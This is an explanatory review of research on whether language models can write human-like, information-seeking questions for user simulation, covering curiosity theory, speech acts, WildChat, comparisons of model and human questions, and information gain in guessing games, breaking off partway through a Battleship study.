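# Can language models simulate human curiosity? How generated questions differ from the ones people ask

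## What makes a question an attempt to find something out?

In user simulation, a computer program, now usually a large language model, writes the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Developers use it to test chatbots without recruiting people and to produce conversations for training other chatbots. Because people use chatbots largely to ask for things, a simulator must, among other tasks, write the questions of someone who does not know the answer.

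*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a web search scenario in which a person's friend is worried about their health after a trip to the UK during the outbreak of mad cow disease. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model given the same backstory wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Everything in the person's query comes from the situation, but the model's query adds the medical name of the human illness, the kind of agent that causes it and a distinction between two of its forms. None of the people who wrote queries from this backstory used those terms. The model's query may well retrieve better pages, but it imitates the person poorly because it already contains much of the information the person would be searching for.

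We can't say exactly what is wrong with it without some account of what a real question is. Psychologists have studied the state of wanting to know, and philosophers of language have studied the act of asking.

### Curiosity and the gap in knowledge

Experimental work on curiosity began in the 1950s with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. He distinguished perceptual curiosity, which a new sight or sound can arouse in humans and other animals, from epistemic curiosity, the drive to know. According to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, Berlyne held that novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict motivate exploration. He called these properties "collative" because a person notices them only by comparing what is in front of them with something else, such as what they expected.

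Berlyne also distinguished two kinds of exploration. Diversive exploration starts in boredom and looks for anything new, whereas specific exploration aims to resolve one uncertainty. Someone who turns over stones on a beach to pass the time is exploring diversively, while someone who wants to know what made the round hole in a particular shell is exploring specifically. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) describes a difference in direction, with boredom pushing people away from monotony towards any richer source of information and curiosity pulling them towards the particular piece they lack.

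The most influential later theory is that of the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when a person perceives a gap in what they know or understand. He wanted a theory that would explain features earlier ones had neglected, such as curiosity's intensity, how quickly it passes, and its tendency to disappoint once satisfied. Golman and Loewenstein, in *The desire for knowledge and wisdom*, later gave the gap a formal shape. They represent it as a question with many possible answers, of which the person is aware, and they associate diversive curiosity with opening such gaps and specific curiosity with filling them. (Once a gap is a set of possible answers, one can also calculate how many bits of uncertainty a question should remove on average, which is its expected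 information gain.)

Psychologists still disagree about whether curiosity is unpleasant. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* points out that many who reject that part of Loewenstein's theory still accept his idea of an information gap. That idea is the part that matters for judging questions. According to the theory, curiosity depends on the size of the gap and ends when the gap closes. As *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains, a person who knows nothing about a subject cannot see what is missing, and a person who knows nearly all of it has little left to want, so curiosity peaks somewhere in between.

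A real question therefore always contains some knowledge. The person who typed the mad cow query knew that the disease exists and suspected that humans can catch it. Knowledge in a question is a problem only when a real asker would get it by reading the answer. The model's query about prions contains knowledge of this kind.

### Sincere questions and other uses of the question mark

Speech-act theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by saying things, such as promising, ordering or asking. In his 1969 book *Speech Acts*, John Searle set out conditions for each of these. Someone who asks a question in the full sense does not know the answer, and it is not obvious that the hearer would have given it without being asked. The speaker wants the information, which makes the question sincere, and the utterance counts as an attempt to get it from the hearer.

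Searle noted that exam questions are an exception. A teacher who asks for the capital of Peru knows the answer and wants to find out whether the pupil does. Language models have been asked both kinds of question. At first, researchers mostly asked them questions the researchers could already answer, as Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) observe in *Quriosity*. People now ask them questions because they do not know the answers.

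People ask questions for reasons other than finding something out, and testing someone's knowledge is only one of them. "Could you close the window?" is a request, and "How are you?" is often just a greeting. "Are you sure?" is often an objection, and *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) counts it as one when people say it to a chatbot. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) gives "Would you like me to continue?" as an example of a question that keeps a conversation going, and "Isn't this clearly best?" as one that steers the listener. It distinguishes these from curiosity-oriented questions, which explore a gap in knowledge, a cause, an assumption or an alternative.

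Curiosity-oriented questions and sincere ones overlap only partly. "What format should I use?" can be sincere, though nobody would call it curious. "What assumptions are you making?" sounds curious, but a tutor may ask it after already spotting the assumption. Insincerity doesn't make a question defective. Real users ask "are you sure?" out of irritation, and a simulator that never did so would imitate them less accurately.

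### A test of behaviour

Searle's conditions concern what a speaker knows and wants. A transcript does not record either directly, but it should contain evidence of both. What the asker does not know shapes what the question asks for and takes for granted, and wanting the answer shows in what the asker does after receiving it. As a working test, a question is information-seeking if its content depends on what the asker does not know and its answer changes what the asker thinks or does next.

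*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to judge a question's content. The question "how to manage diabetes" suggests that the asker knows diabetes is a disease that needs daily management but doesn't know the steps. Once the asker learns those steps, the question should disappear or become narrower. Whether a question depends in this way on what the asker knows is easiest to check when an experimenter controls what the asker has seen. The search queries that Ma and colleagues used for comparison came from crowd workers who had read only a backstory, so any concept from outside it had to come from the workers themselves. Ordinary chat logs allow less certainty because the askers are strangers, and one who writes "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob" may be a neurologist.

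*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a case that fails the other test, whether the answer has any effect. A simulated user asked for logo and banner images. One AI agent delivered the image files, while another left the workspace empty and gave instructions for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called the package "perfect" both times, so whether it received the images made no difference to its verdict.

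A single exchange rarely shows whether a question was an attempt to find something out. People often read an answer, are satisfied, and close the window without leaving any sign in the log that the answer changed what they think. Researchers would like to know what the same person would have done if the answer had been different, but they can only approximate this by comparing many conversations or by replaying one conversation with different replies.

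The test measures behaviour and leaves open whether a language model feels curious. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues explain in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that even in humans and animals, curiosity is a hidden state that scientists infer from exploration. Researchers can also ask people about it, and *Curiosity Is Contagious* identifies curiosity both by what learners report and by what they do afterwards. A model's report is much weaker evidence, because a model trained on human writing can produce sentences about being fascinated whether or not anything in it corresponds to them. A model that passed the test would have done what a curious person does, but it might not feel the deprivation that Loewenstein describes. Nor would failing show that a model feels no curiosity, since it might simply be bad at asking questions. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues likewise use "model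 curiosity" to refer only to observable behaviour.

### Whose ignorance is it?

The test applies differently when the model asks for itself than when it asks for someone else. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, and it asks who will read it. The chatbot is asking for itself, and its ignorance is real in the only sense the test requires, because it doesn't know who the reader is and can't tell from the conversation. The answer can also change the letter.

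A model that writes a user's questions must ask about what someone else, often an invented person, doesn't know. The model may be able to answer the question itself, and it must keep that knowledge out of the wording. Some experiments never supply an answer. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) told models to assume they came from a given country and to generate a number of questions on a topic. Researchers can examine the content of such questions, but the asker never receives a reply that could change what it does.

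Language models are awkward in the user's role because of how developers train them. Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model that only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions if the passage looks like a quiz. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and usually reward it for further replies that people or other models rate highly. This produces an assistant model, and nearly all of the extra training teaches it to answer.

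The easiest user simulator to build is an assistant model prompted to act as a user, here called a role-played simulator. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening message of a real conversation and the chatbot's reply, then asked them to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have stopped there. Twelve people wrote fifty prompts for this task. Some prompts told the model to pretend to be human, or lazy, while others tried to override its tendency to write polite, flowery prose.

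The alternative is a trained simulator, a model that developers have trained on real users' messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used logs of ChatGPT conversations to train base models to write the user's side. The last training example from each conversation taught the simulator to end it. They consider a base model neutral and think it can be trained towards either of two opposing roles, user or assistant.

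Either kind of simulator usually needs a user intent, a short description of what the simulated user is after. Naous and colleagues found that a simulator is hard to steer without an intent but merely repeats one that is fully detailed. They had GPT-4o write the intents by summarising each conversation without specifics. GPT-4o's input was the whole conversation, including the chatbot's answers, so a careless summary could give the simulator information that the real person learned only later. The instruction to stay general reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

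### WildChat as a sample of people

The logs in that study came from WildChat, which much of the other research on simulated users also uses for comparison with real people. To build it, Wenting Zhao and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to record their conversations anonymously. They collected a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns, and a later release includes conversations up to July 2025. In the original collection, 53% of the turns are in English, 15.9% in Chinese and 10.5% in Russian.

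WildChat is valuable because nobody was asked to write its messages, but it has serious faults as a sample of people in general. Its users found the service through Hugging Face, a site that mainly serves AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's mass-market chatbot, and found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Many of the later WildChat conversations are templates that programs sent in bulk. Naous and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their English conversations as near-duplicates, and *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing such logs, reports a cluster of people generating prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

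WildChat's mix of tasks is also a drawback for studying curiosity. In the part that Hicke and Tomlinson analysed, which stops before September 2024, requests to generate text rose from 22.8% of tasks to 55.3%, while simple factual lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A simulator can therefore match WildChat closely even if it has rarely had to imitate someone who wants to find something out. Another risk is that newer models may have been trained on the logs, which are public.

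### Matching the average and matching the reaction

Even with a perfect sample, "agrees with real users" can mean two things. A simulator can match how often users do something, which is distribution match, or how their behaviour changes when the assistant's does, which is response match. Suppose an assistant explains to 200 people why their bread did not rise, but leaves out the cause for 100 of them. Ten people ask a follow-up question after the full explanation and forty after the incomplete one, so a quarter of all users ask again. In the same 200 conversations, a simulator asks again 25 times after each kind of explanation. Its distribution match is perfect because its overall rate is also a quarter, but it has no response match because it asks just as often when the cause is included as when it is left out.

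Huang calls the two properties level and effect. To measure effect, Huang subtracts the difference that the assistant's behaviour makes to real users from the difference it makes to simulated ones. In the bread example, the result is 0 − 30, or −30 percentage points. A result of zero would mean a perfect response match.

The failure also appears in real conversations. In WildChat conversations where the chatbot had taken a stand on something the user believed, Huang found that 20.5% of the real users who replied pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on one of OpenAI's GPT models pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it missed the 12-point difference seen in real users. Claude Opus 5.5, which Huang tried on a smaller set, did react to being contradicted, pushing back in 43.4% of cases after challenges and 23.6% after endorsements, but this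 was about twice as often as the real users in that set. The exact sizes deserve some caution because a language model did the labelling and the chatbot's stance was not randomised, but it is clear enough that a simulator can achieve one of the two kinds of match without the other.

Liang Chen points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) that a simulator may look realistic on average even though it misjudges both buyers and non-buyers, because the errors run in opposite directions and cancel.

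Studies that compare real and simulated users often compare distributions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compare users on eight dimensions, from message length to displayed emotion. Such work can show that a simulator is too wordy or too cheerful. Whether its questions seek information depends on response match, because the answer to a question has to affect what the simulator does next. A simulator could match the distribution of follow-up questions perfectly by drawing them at random in the right proportions, without using any of the replies.

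## How do the questions models write differ from the ones people ask?

Most studies that compare generated questions with human ones look at single questions, so they measure distribution match. A typical study collects questions people have asked, has a model write questions in a similar setting, sorts both sets into types and compares the share of each type. The results depend heavily on whose questions the study collects, because people ask very different things in different places.

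### What people ask, and where

Ceraolo and colleagues collected 13,500 English questions in a dataset called Quriosity. People had typed a third of them into Google or Bing, posted a third on the question-and-answer site Quora and sent the rest to ChatGPT. The researchers also drew 500 questions from each of six tests that developers use to score language models, including tests of reading comprehension and school mathematics. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each question as open-ended if it allowed answers with different meanings. It classified 68% of the Quriosity questions as open-ended, against 30% of the test questions.

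The natural questions were also more often about causes and effects (42% against 23%). Most of these causal questions do not contain the word "why". Those with "how" outnumber those with "why" by more than three to one, presumably because someone who asks how to do something wants to know what would cause it to happen. GPT-4 labelled the questions, and the researchers steered it towards the judgements of two experts. The experts agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but this gap is 19 points.

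The averages combine three channels that differ widely. Causal questions make up 59% of questions on Quora, 46% in chatbot logs, and only 22% in search queries. About three-quarters of the search queries ask for a remembered fact, the most common kind of question on Quora asks for an evaluation, and 38% of the chatbot questions ask the model to create something. Ceraolo and colleagues call the whole collection curiosity-driven, but their term is broader than "curiosity-oriented question" is here, since it covers requests that don't seek information, such as one for a limerick about a cat.

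Some of the contrast comes from how other researchers had filtered the data. The Bing set kept only queries that looked for a specific answer and that human judges could answer from passages. The Google set kept queries that matched certain sentence patterns and returned a Wikipedia page in the top five results. Both filters favour factual questions, so real search traffic may be less factual than these figures suggest. Even so, a model whose questions were 40% causal would seem incurious compared with Quora's users but unusually curious compared with people typing search queries.

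### What a question is for

Jung, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, compared what people's and models' questions do in a conversation. They collected 3,564 posts from 2024 on r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for questions people might feel silly asking elsewhere, and the 38,205 comments on them. Half of the posts had several comments that contained questions, and the other half had none. The researchers then had models reply to the same posts. The study therefore compares questions asked in response to a post, and the models ask for themselves instead of playing the person who posted.

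They had OpenAI's o3 sort the questions using a scheme that the linguists Tanya Stivers and N. J. Enfield devised for natural conversation. A request for information is a genuine question with no other main purpose. A repair question, such as "He went where?", deals with trouble in hearing or understanding, and a request for confirmation states something for the other person to confirm. An assessment seeks agreement ("Isn't it beautiful out today?"), while a rhetorical question makes a point. The scheme also has a class for suggestions, offers and requests, one for questions that people mutter to nobody in particular, and one for everything else, including challenges. The o3 labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 136 questions, although o3 was also one of the models under study.

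The others were OLMo 2, Llama 4, Qwen3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or 2025, so they lag behind current models. Each model received every post with four different prompts. The first contained only the post's title and text. The second invited the model to ask questions if necessary, and the third listed the types in the scheme. The fourth told the model that it was a Reddit user and should write a natural comment in casual language, without sounding like a chatbot.

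When given only the post, GPT-4o and OLMo 2 asked far fewer questions than people did. The other four models relied heavily on rhetorical questions and requests for information. All six made fewer suggestions than people and asked less often for confirmation or repair, and challenges were almost absent, at under 0.04%. The models also resembled one another, with nine of the fifteen pairs showing no significant difference in their mix of question types.

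Jung and colleagues measured the gap between people's and models' mixes of question types using Euclidean distance. Suppose there were only three types of question, and 50% of people's questions were requests for information, 30% were rhetorical and 20% sought confirmation, while a model's shares were 80%, 20% and 0%. The differences are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.14, which has a square root of about 0.37. Identical mixes would score 0, and the maximum score is about 1.41, when people ask only one type and the model asks only another. The score doesn't show which types a model asks too often or too rarely. A model with shares of 20%, 40% and 40% would also score 0.37, although it requests information less often than people do, not more often.

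These are the distances that Jung and colleagues found between each model and the Reddit commenters:

| Model | Post only | Invited to ask | Told to imitate a Reddit user | Given the list of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.383 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.428 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.717 | 0.412 | 0.646 |
| Llama 4 | 0.231 | 0.774 | 0.270 | 0.597 |
| o3 | 0.582 | 0.435 | 0.536 | 0.404 |
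| Qwen3 | 0.554 | 0.536 | 0.570 | 0.401 |

Telling a model to imitate a Reddit user widened the gap between its questions and people's for four of the six models. The increases for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are too small to support much of a conclusion, but GPT-4o's questions became clearly less like people's. The two models that improved did so only slightly. With this prompt, the models asked too many rhetorical questions and too many that seek agreement, such as "Who wouldn't want to be able to do that?" The prompt was mostly about tone, which the models matched, and it included no information about what this particular Reddit user didn't know.

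The invitation to ask questions had its worst effect on the two models that had started closest to people. Llama 4's distance from people more than tripled and GPT-4o's more than doubled, mainly because requests for information crowded out other types of question. (Jung and colleagues put the largest excess of such requests at 85.1 percentage points. A gap that large in one type would alone make the distance at least 0.851, which is more than any value in the table, so the two analyses probably count questions differently.) The list of question types helped four models a great deal and hurt the same two. No prompt helped every model, and none reliably made them challenge anyone.

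With the plain prompt, OLMo 2 was the only model whose mix of questions did not differ significantly from people's. But its distance from people's mix, 0.383, was larger than those of GPT-4o and Llama 4, which did differ significantly. OLMo 2 generated few questions, so a real difference would be hard to detect.

### A crowd and an assistant

A higher count of requests for information is also poor evidence that a model is more curious than people, because many of the models' requests sought little information. People's requests were short and usually stood alone. The models put theirs inside or at the end of long answers, and relied on stock phrases such as "Would you like to know more about…?" and "Do any of these perspectives resonate with you?" The Reddit scheme counts these as requests for information, though an offer to explain more is closer to a question that keeps a conversation going.

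In one post in the study, someone wondered why some people eat straight from the container instead of using a plate. GPT-4o listed five reasons, from convenience to social influence, then asked whether any matched what the poster had observed. DeepSeek-R1 gave a longer list and asked whether the poster did this too, saying the reply would help it tailor the answer it had just given. A human commenter asked why anyone moves food to a plate before eating it, which exposes the post's assumption that using a plate is normal and needs no explanation. Both models asked about the poster and did not question that assumption.

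The shortage of challenges and bare questions in the models' replies may partly reflect the difference between a crowd and an assistant rather than a difference in curiosity. Posts in the sample averaged about eleven comments, so a commenter could ask "why?" or make a joke and leave the answer to somebody else. A model writes only one reply and has been trained to make it complete. This is still a problem for developers who want a model to play a user, because users don't write complete answers either, and the imitation prompt did not stop models from writing them.

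If assistant training is responsible, base models should ask more like people. Jung and colleagues tested this in the three model families for which they had both base and further-trained versions. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen3 asked for information and confirmation more often than their assistant versions did, but in Llama 4 the assistant version asked more. Assistant training raised the share of rhetorical questions in Llama 4 and Qwen3 and made no significant difference in OLMo 2. Jung and colleagues conclude that current training methods appear to constrain question-asking, which the results for information requests support in OLMo 2 and Qwen3 but contradict in Llama 4.

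A base model may also have picked up stock phrases from chatbots, since web text from recent years contains plenty of chatbot transcripts. One sample reply, labeled only "OLMo" and apparently from the base model, opens with the word "Assistant" and ends with a question about whether any of these reasons resonate.

### Do models prefer questions that need long answers?

Other researchers give a model a passage and ask it to write questions about it. According to The Decoder's *LLM-generated questions differ from human questions, study finds*, about 44% of AI-generated questions call for a detailed explanation, while people tend to ask for plain facts. That figure comes from one model in the study the article covers, *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the first version of the paper, 43.8% of the questions from Meta's Llama 3.1 asked for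 a description or characterisation, compared with 28.7% of GPT-4o's. A later version covers four models, whose shares range from about 27% to 45%. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the range widened to between 24% and 49%.

So no single percentage is very reliable, but the difference is in the same direction every time. Such questions made up 3% and 1.5% of the two human collections that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. The models' questions also needed longer answers. Even after GPT-4o shortened each answer as far as it could without lowering its quality rating, the answers averaged 7 to 14 words, depending on the model, compared with about two words in the human collections.

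Those two words result from who wrote the human questions. The questions in TriviaQA come from trivia enthusiasts, and those in HotpotQA come from paid workers who read several Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions combining facts from them. Both collections exist to test question-answering systems, and a test is much easier to mark when each answer is a name or a date. The comparison shows that models ask differently from quiz-setters. It can't support The Decoder's statement about people in general, and Quriosity suggests that the statement is wrong, since most questions people ask when they actually want to know something are open-ended.

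A better human reference would probably shrink the difference without eliminating it. Borah and colleagues, in their 2025 study of curiosity across cultures, used questions that people had posted on Yahoo! Answers and still found the models' questions more open-ended. Their prompt may have contributed. It gave a topic as broad as "Society & Culture" with no event or worry to ask about, and a writer with nothing particular to find out tends to ask something general.

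The model had even less to find out in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the prompt required it to write questions that the passage answers, as an examiner would. One passage, on the American gold dollar, reports that the mint at Dahlonega struck 1,566 of the coins in 1860 and that the few known survivors are great rarities. From this, a model wrote a question about the significance of the gold dollars produced at Dahlonega in 1860. Only someone who had read the passage would know that there was any significance to ask about, and that person would already know the answer.

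*LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) describes a small trial comparing exam questions written by ChatGPT with ones written by an instructor. The instructor wrote 32 questions for a course and obtained ChatGPT counterparts for 24 of them, rejecting drafts until one was good enough to use. Students correctly identified who had written a question about 60% of the time for both kinds. They scored lower on ChatGPT's questions, 74% against 83%. Although both sets of questions had the same purpose, ChatGPT's wording stayed closer to the textbook. The instructor may have drawn on years of other material, or on a sense of what students get wrong.

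Zhang and colleagues also looked at which part of a passage each question draws on. The HotpotQA workers' questions cluster near the beginning, which the researchers attribute to how the work was organised. The models' questions are spread more evenly, with slightly fewer at both ends. But a single generated question covered slightly less of the passage than a human one, between 28% and 32% of its words compared with about 34%. This might be expected, since the workers were told to combine facts.

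### Wording and substance

A difference in what the asker wants matters more than a difference in wording. One way to tell these differences apart is to check whether one good answer would satisfy both questions. For example, "Why?" under a post about eating from the tub and "What specific factors lead people to do this?" have the same answer, so they differ only in style.

*AGENT-CQ* (2024) compares human and model versions of the clarifying questions a search system asks when a query is vague. The human questions averaged 9.7 words and a fifth-grade reading level. One way of prompting a GPT model produced questions averaging 23.5 words at a college reading level, while another matched the human length but still used harder words. Questions beginning "What specific" came almost exclusively from models. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average lengths are similar, but the models' questions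 vary less in length, with standard deviations between about 4 and 6 words, compared with 6.5 for the trivia writers and 10 for the HotpotQA workers. A simulator with this fault would produce questions that are believable individually but too uniform as a group.

Jung and colleagues searched for such markers automatically, by extracting features from the questions and testing which ones predicted whether a person or a model wrote them. A bare "why" suggested a human writer among requests for information, and dismissive questions like "Who cares" did among rhetorical ones. Given a random pair of rhetorical questions, one human and one generated, the features would identify the human one only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

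In the same analysis, models asked about the other person's preferences and feelings more often than people did, a difference that rewording would not remove. The answer to "Do any of these resonate with you?" is a fact about the reader, so it would not satisfy someone who had asked why people eat from the container. The missing challenges are also a difference in substance, because answering a challenge requires a justification, while answering a polite request for more detail does not.

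### Asking as someone from somewhere

The differences in substance are clearest when a model has to ask as a particular kind of person. Borah and colleagues compared questions from Yahoo! Answers in 18 countries, on 16 topics, with questions that six models wrote in the role of people from those countries. On family and relationships, an Argentinian asked, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?" A model playing an Argentinian asked how to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities. For France, under society and culture, the model asked what role public holidays play in French society. A visitor or a student writing a school essay might ask this, but people who live in France have spent those holidays with their families and have little reason to.

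*The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026) describes a project that maps the causal beliefs expressed in Reddit communities' posts and comments to test whether members' "why" questions grow out of what they already believe. A model prompted with only a country's name has no such beliefs to start from, apart from what its training associates with the country.

Borah and colleagues scored the style of questions on four measures: ambiguity, rhetorical devices, open-endedness and how well a question ties its concepts together. People's questions scored higher than the models' on ambiguity and on tying concepts together. Their scores also varied nearly three times as much between countries as the models' did, so the researchers conclude that models flatten cultural differences. The models' questions were closest to people's in Western countries and furthest from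 them in East Asia. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, was the closest overall, and GPT-5 was the furthest.

Translation weakens these results somewhat. Google Translate turned the non-English questions into English before they were scored. One of the French examples reads, "Does the multiplication of the arts give a culture nectar?", and it is hard to tell how much of its ambiguity came from the asker. Machine translation could add ambiguity and variation between countries, mostly outside the English-speaking West. The researchers urge caution about the results for rhetorical devices but think the other measures remain largely valid. Translation doesn't explain the problem with the French visitor's question, which is in what it asks.

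Borah and colleagues also compared interests. They counted how many questions each topic attracted in each country, then asked models to rank the topics that people there would be most curious about. Only Llama 3 8B's rankings correlated positively with the human ones, with an average of 0.17, while GPT-4o's correlation was −0.29. Models ranked family and entertainment high, while the archive had more questions about arts and humanities, beauty, and business. The comparison is imperfect because it sets requested rankings against questions people actually typed, and one website's users may not represent their country. Still, the models' errors were not random, as they did best where people's interests matched the national stereotype, such as family and entertainment in Argentina and Brazil. Llama 3 8B also made Western askers more individualistic and Asian and Latin American ones more collectivist,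 as older cross-cultural psychology predicts, but the real users showed no such clear pattern.

### Better marks than people

If generated questions are longer, tidier and more general than human ones, a judge asked to pick good questions may well prefer them. This problem arose in early work on simulated search users. In *Simulating Follow-up Questions in Conversational Search*, Kiesel, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and three small open models a search system's answer and told them to write the questions they would ask on first reading it. Human judges then decided whether each question was valid, related to the answer, informative and specific. A question could meet each criterion only if it met the ones before it.

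On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and the people did about equally well. On the other, which had questions from about thirty people for each answer, the judges found 87% of GPT-4's questions specific but only 40% of the people's. They rejected another 40% of the people's questions as invalid follow-ups. GPT-4's questions are therefore better for a feature that suggests questions to users, but using them to test a search system would leave out the muddled questions it will have to handle.

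Kiesel and colleagues also measured how close in meaning the generated questions were to human ones. The scores depended more on the number of human questions per answer than on the model. GPT-4 scored 0.68 on the dataset with thirty human questions per answer and 0.22 on the other, which mostly had one. A generated question is more likely to resemble one of thirty questions than a single one, so a low score may mean only that other people would also have asked something else. Training the small models on the dataset with mostly one question per answer made their questions less similar to the human ones in the other dataset.

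The researchers tried to simulate different kinds of user by adding a line to the prompt. It described the user as either a savvy person who asks elaborate questions or a naive one who asks simple questions, and as caring about either reasons or implications. These changes barely affected the questions. The models were old and small by today's standards, but the result fits the later failure of Jung and colleagues' imitation prompt. A label like "naive" doesn't tell the model which facts the person lacks.

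### Asking without an instruction

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to write questions. Borah and colleagues also tested whether a model would ask one without being told to. They wrote 70 statements that invite a follow-up, such as a remark that a guest at someone's house walked straight into the kitchen. In the system prompt, they described the model as a "CURIOUS agent" interested in culture but did not tell it to ask anything. Two people judged whether the model asked for information and whether its question was relevant.

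Llama 3 8B wrote no questions with this prompt alone. Given the statement that football matches in Brazil come with unique social rituals, it wrote that it was "intrigued" by them and went on to describe the chanting. The researchers had also trained two versions of the model on questions from Brazil, the UK and the Philippines. One version, in which training could change all of the model's weights, wrote a question in 20% of cases and often wrote "I am interested in…" followed by more statements. The other, which kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones called an adapter, wrote a question in 75% of cases. Nearly all the questions were relevant. The adapter version responded to the football statement with "What are some popular traditions in Brazilian football?", which asks for information the statement had left out.

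The 75% overstates how spontaneously the model asks questions. GPT-4o had written an invented remark to go before each human question in the training data, so both versions had practised the test's format of following a statement with a question. The comparison between them is also not quite fair, because the adapter version had learned from Reddit alone and the other from Reddit and Yahoo! Answers. The experiment does show that training can produce a habit of asking questions where describing curiosity in the prompt does not. The best training set-ups also narrowed the gap in style between the model's questions and people's by up to half.

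No one answered the model's questions in that test. In a further experiment, Borah and colleagues had a model ask and answer one or two questions before judging what is acceptable or customary in different countries. When the trained version wrote the questions and the original model answered them without outside information, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 7.7 percentage points on three tests.

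## Do models ask questions that reduce their uncertainty?

In a guessing game such as Twenty Questions, one player asks questions to discover another player's secret. Every question gets a reply, and an experimenter who knows the possible secrets can calculate how far each reply narrows them down. Ordinary conversations rarely meet all these conditions, so guessing games are the cleanest test of whether a question seeks information. They measure what a model's questions accomplish, which a curiosity questionnaire can't do because it records only what the model writes about itself.

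### Measuring a question in bits

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It depends on how many possibilities remain and how likely each one is. If they have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

When N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy simplifies to log₂ N. For sixteen equally likely animals, it is 4 bits, because halving sixteen four times leaves one.

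The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

EIG = H(before) − [P(answer 1) × H(after answer 1) + P(answer 2) × H(after answer 2) + …]

Suppose eight of the sixteen animals are mammals. "Is it a mammal?" leaves eight animals whatever the answer is, so entropy falls from 4 bits to 3 and the question gains 1 bit. "Is it the otter?" identifies the animal one time in sixteen. Otherwise it leaves fifteen animals, with an entropy of about 3.91 bits. The average entropy afterwards is 15/16 × 3.91, or about 3.66 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.34 bits. A player who always halves the remaining animals needs exactly four questions to identify the animal, while a player who names them one at a time needs 8.4 on average.

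A yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, though a particular answer can provide more, as when the answer to "Is it the otter?" is yes. Questions with more possible answers can have a higher expected gain. If the animals are divided equally among four continents, asking which continent the animal comes from gains 2 bits. A question gains nothing if the asker could already work out the answer.

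### How well people ask

Battleship is a children's game in which players search a grid for hidden ships. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis used it in *Asking and evaluating natural language questions* (2016) to study the questions people make up themselves, because earlier research had concentrated on much simpler queries. Their version, described in their 2018 paper *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, hides three ships on a grid of 36 tiles. A computer can check all 1.6 million possible boards, but that is too many for a person to list. Participants looked at a partly uncovered board and asked questions in ordinary English, such as whether the ships were touching.

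People asked varied and useful questions, but rarely the best one available. In two further experiments, participants judged questions they had not written and strongly preferred the best ones. So people have trouble thinking of a very good question, even though they recognise one easily enough.

Rothe and colleagues also scored questions by how many mistakes the answer should prevent when the player fills in the rest of the board. Asking how many tiles the ships cover has a high expected information gain, since any answer rules out many boards, but the answer prevents few mistakes because it gives no locations. They associate information gain with genuine curiosity, the desire for knowledge for its own sake, and the second score with a student who ignores whatever won't be in the exam. In earlier experiments, where people searched by uncovering tiles, their choices had followed information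 gain more closely than the second score.

In *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), the same three researchers translated people's questions by hand into small computer programs and built a model to predict which questions people would ask. To produce human-like questions, the model had to consider both how informative a question was and how complicated its program was, because people prefer questions that are simple as well as useful.

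### Captains and Spotters

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, turned the task into a two-player game called Collaborative Battleship. Four ships are hidden on a grid of 64 tiles. On each turn, the Captain, who starts with the whole grid covered, either fires at a tile or asks the Spotter a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no, so the Captain can't ask where the ships are. Each game allows 15 questions and 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, swapping roles. They earned a small bonus for each hit and lost part of it for each miss.

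To calculate how much a question would reduce uncertainty, a language model translates it into a short Python program. For "Is there a ship in row A?", the program checks row A and returns true if it finds a ship. There are about a billion possible boards, so a computer samples boards that fit what the Captain has seen and heard so far and runs the program on each. The proportion of sampled boards for which the program returns true, p, is the probability that the answer is yes.

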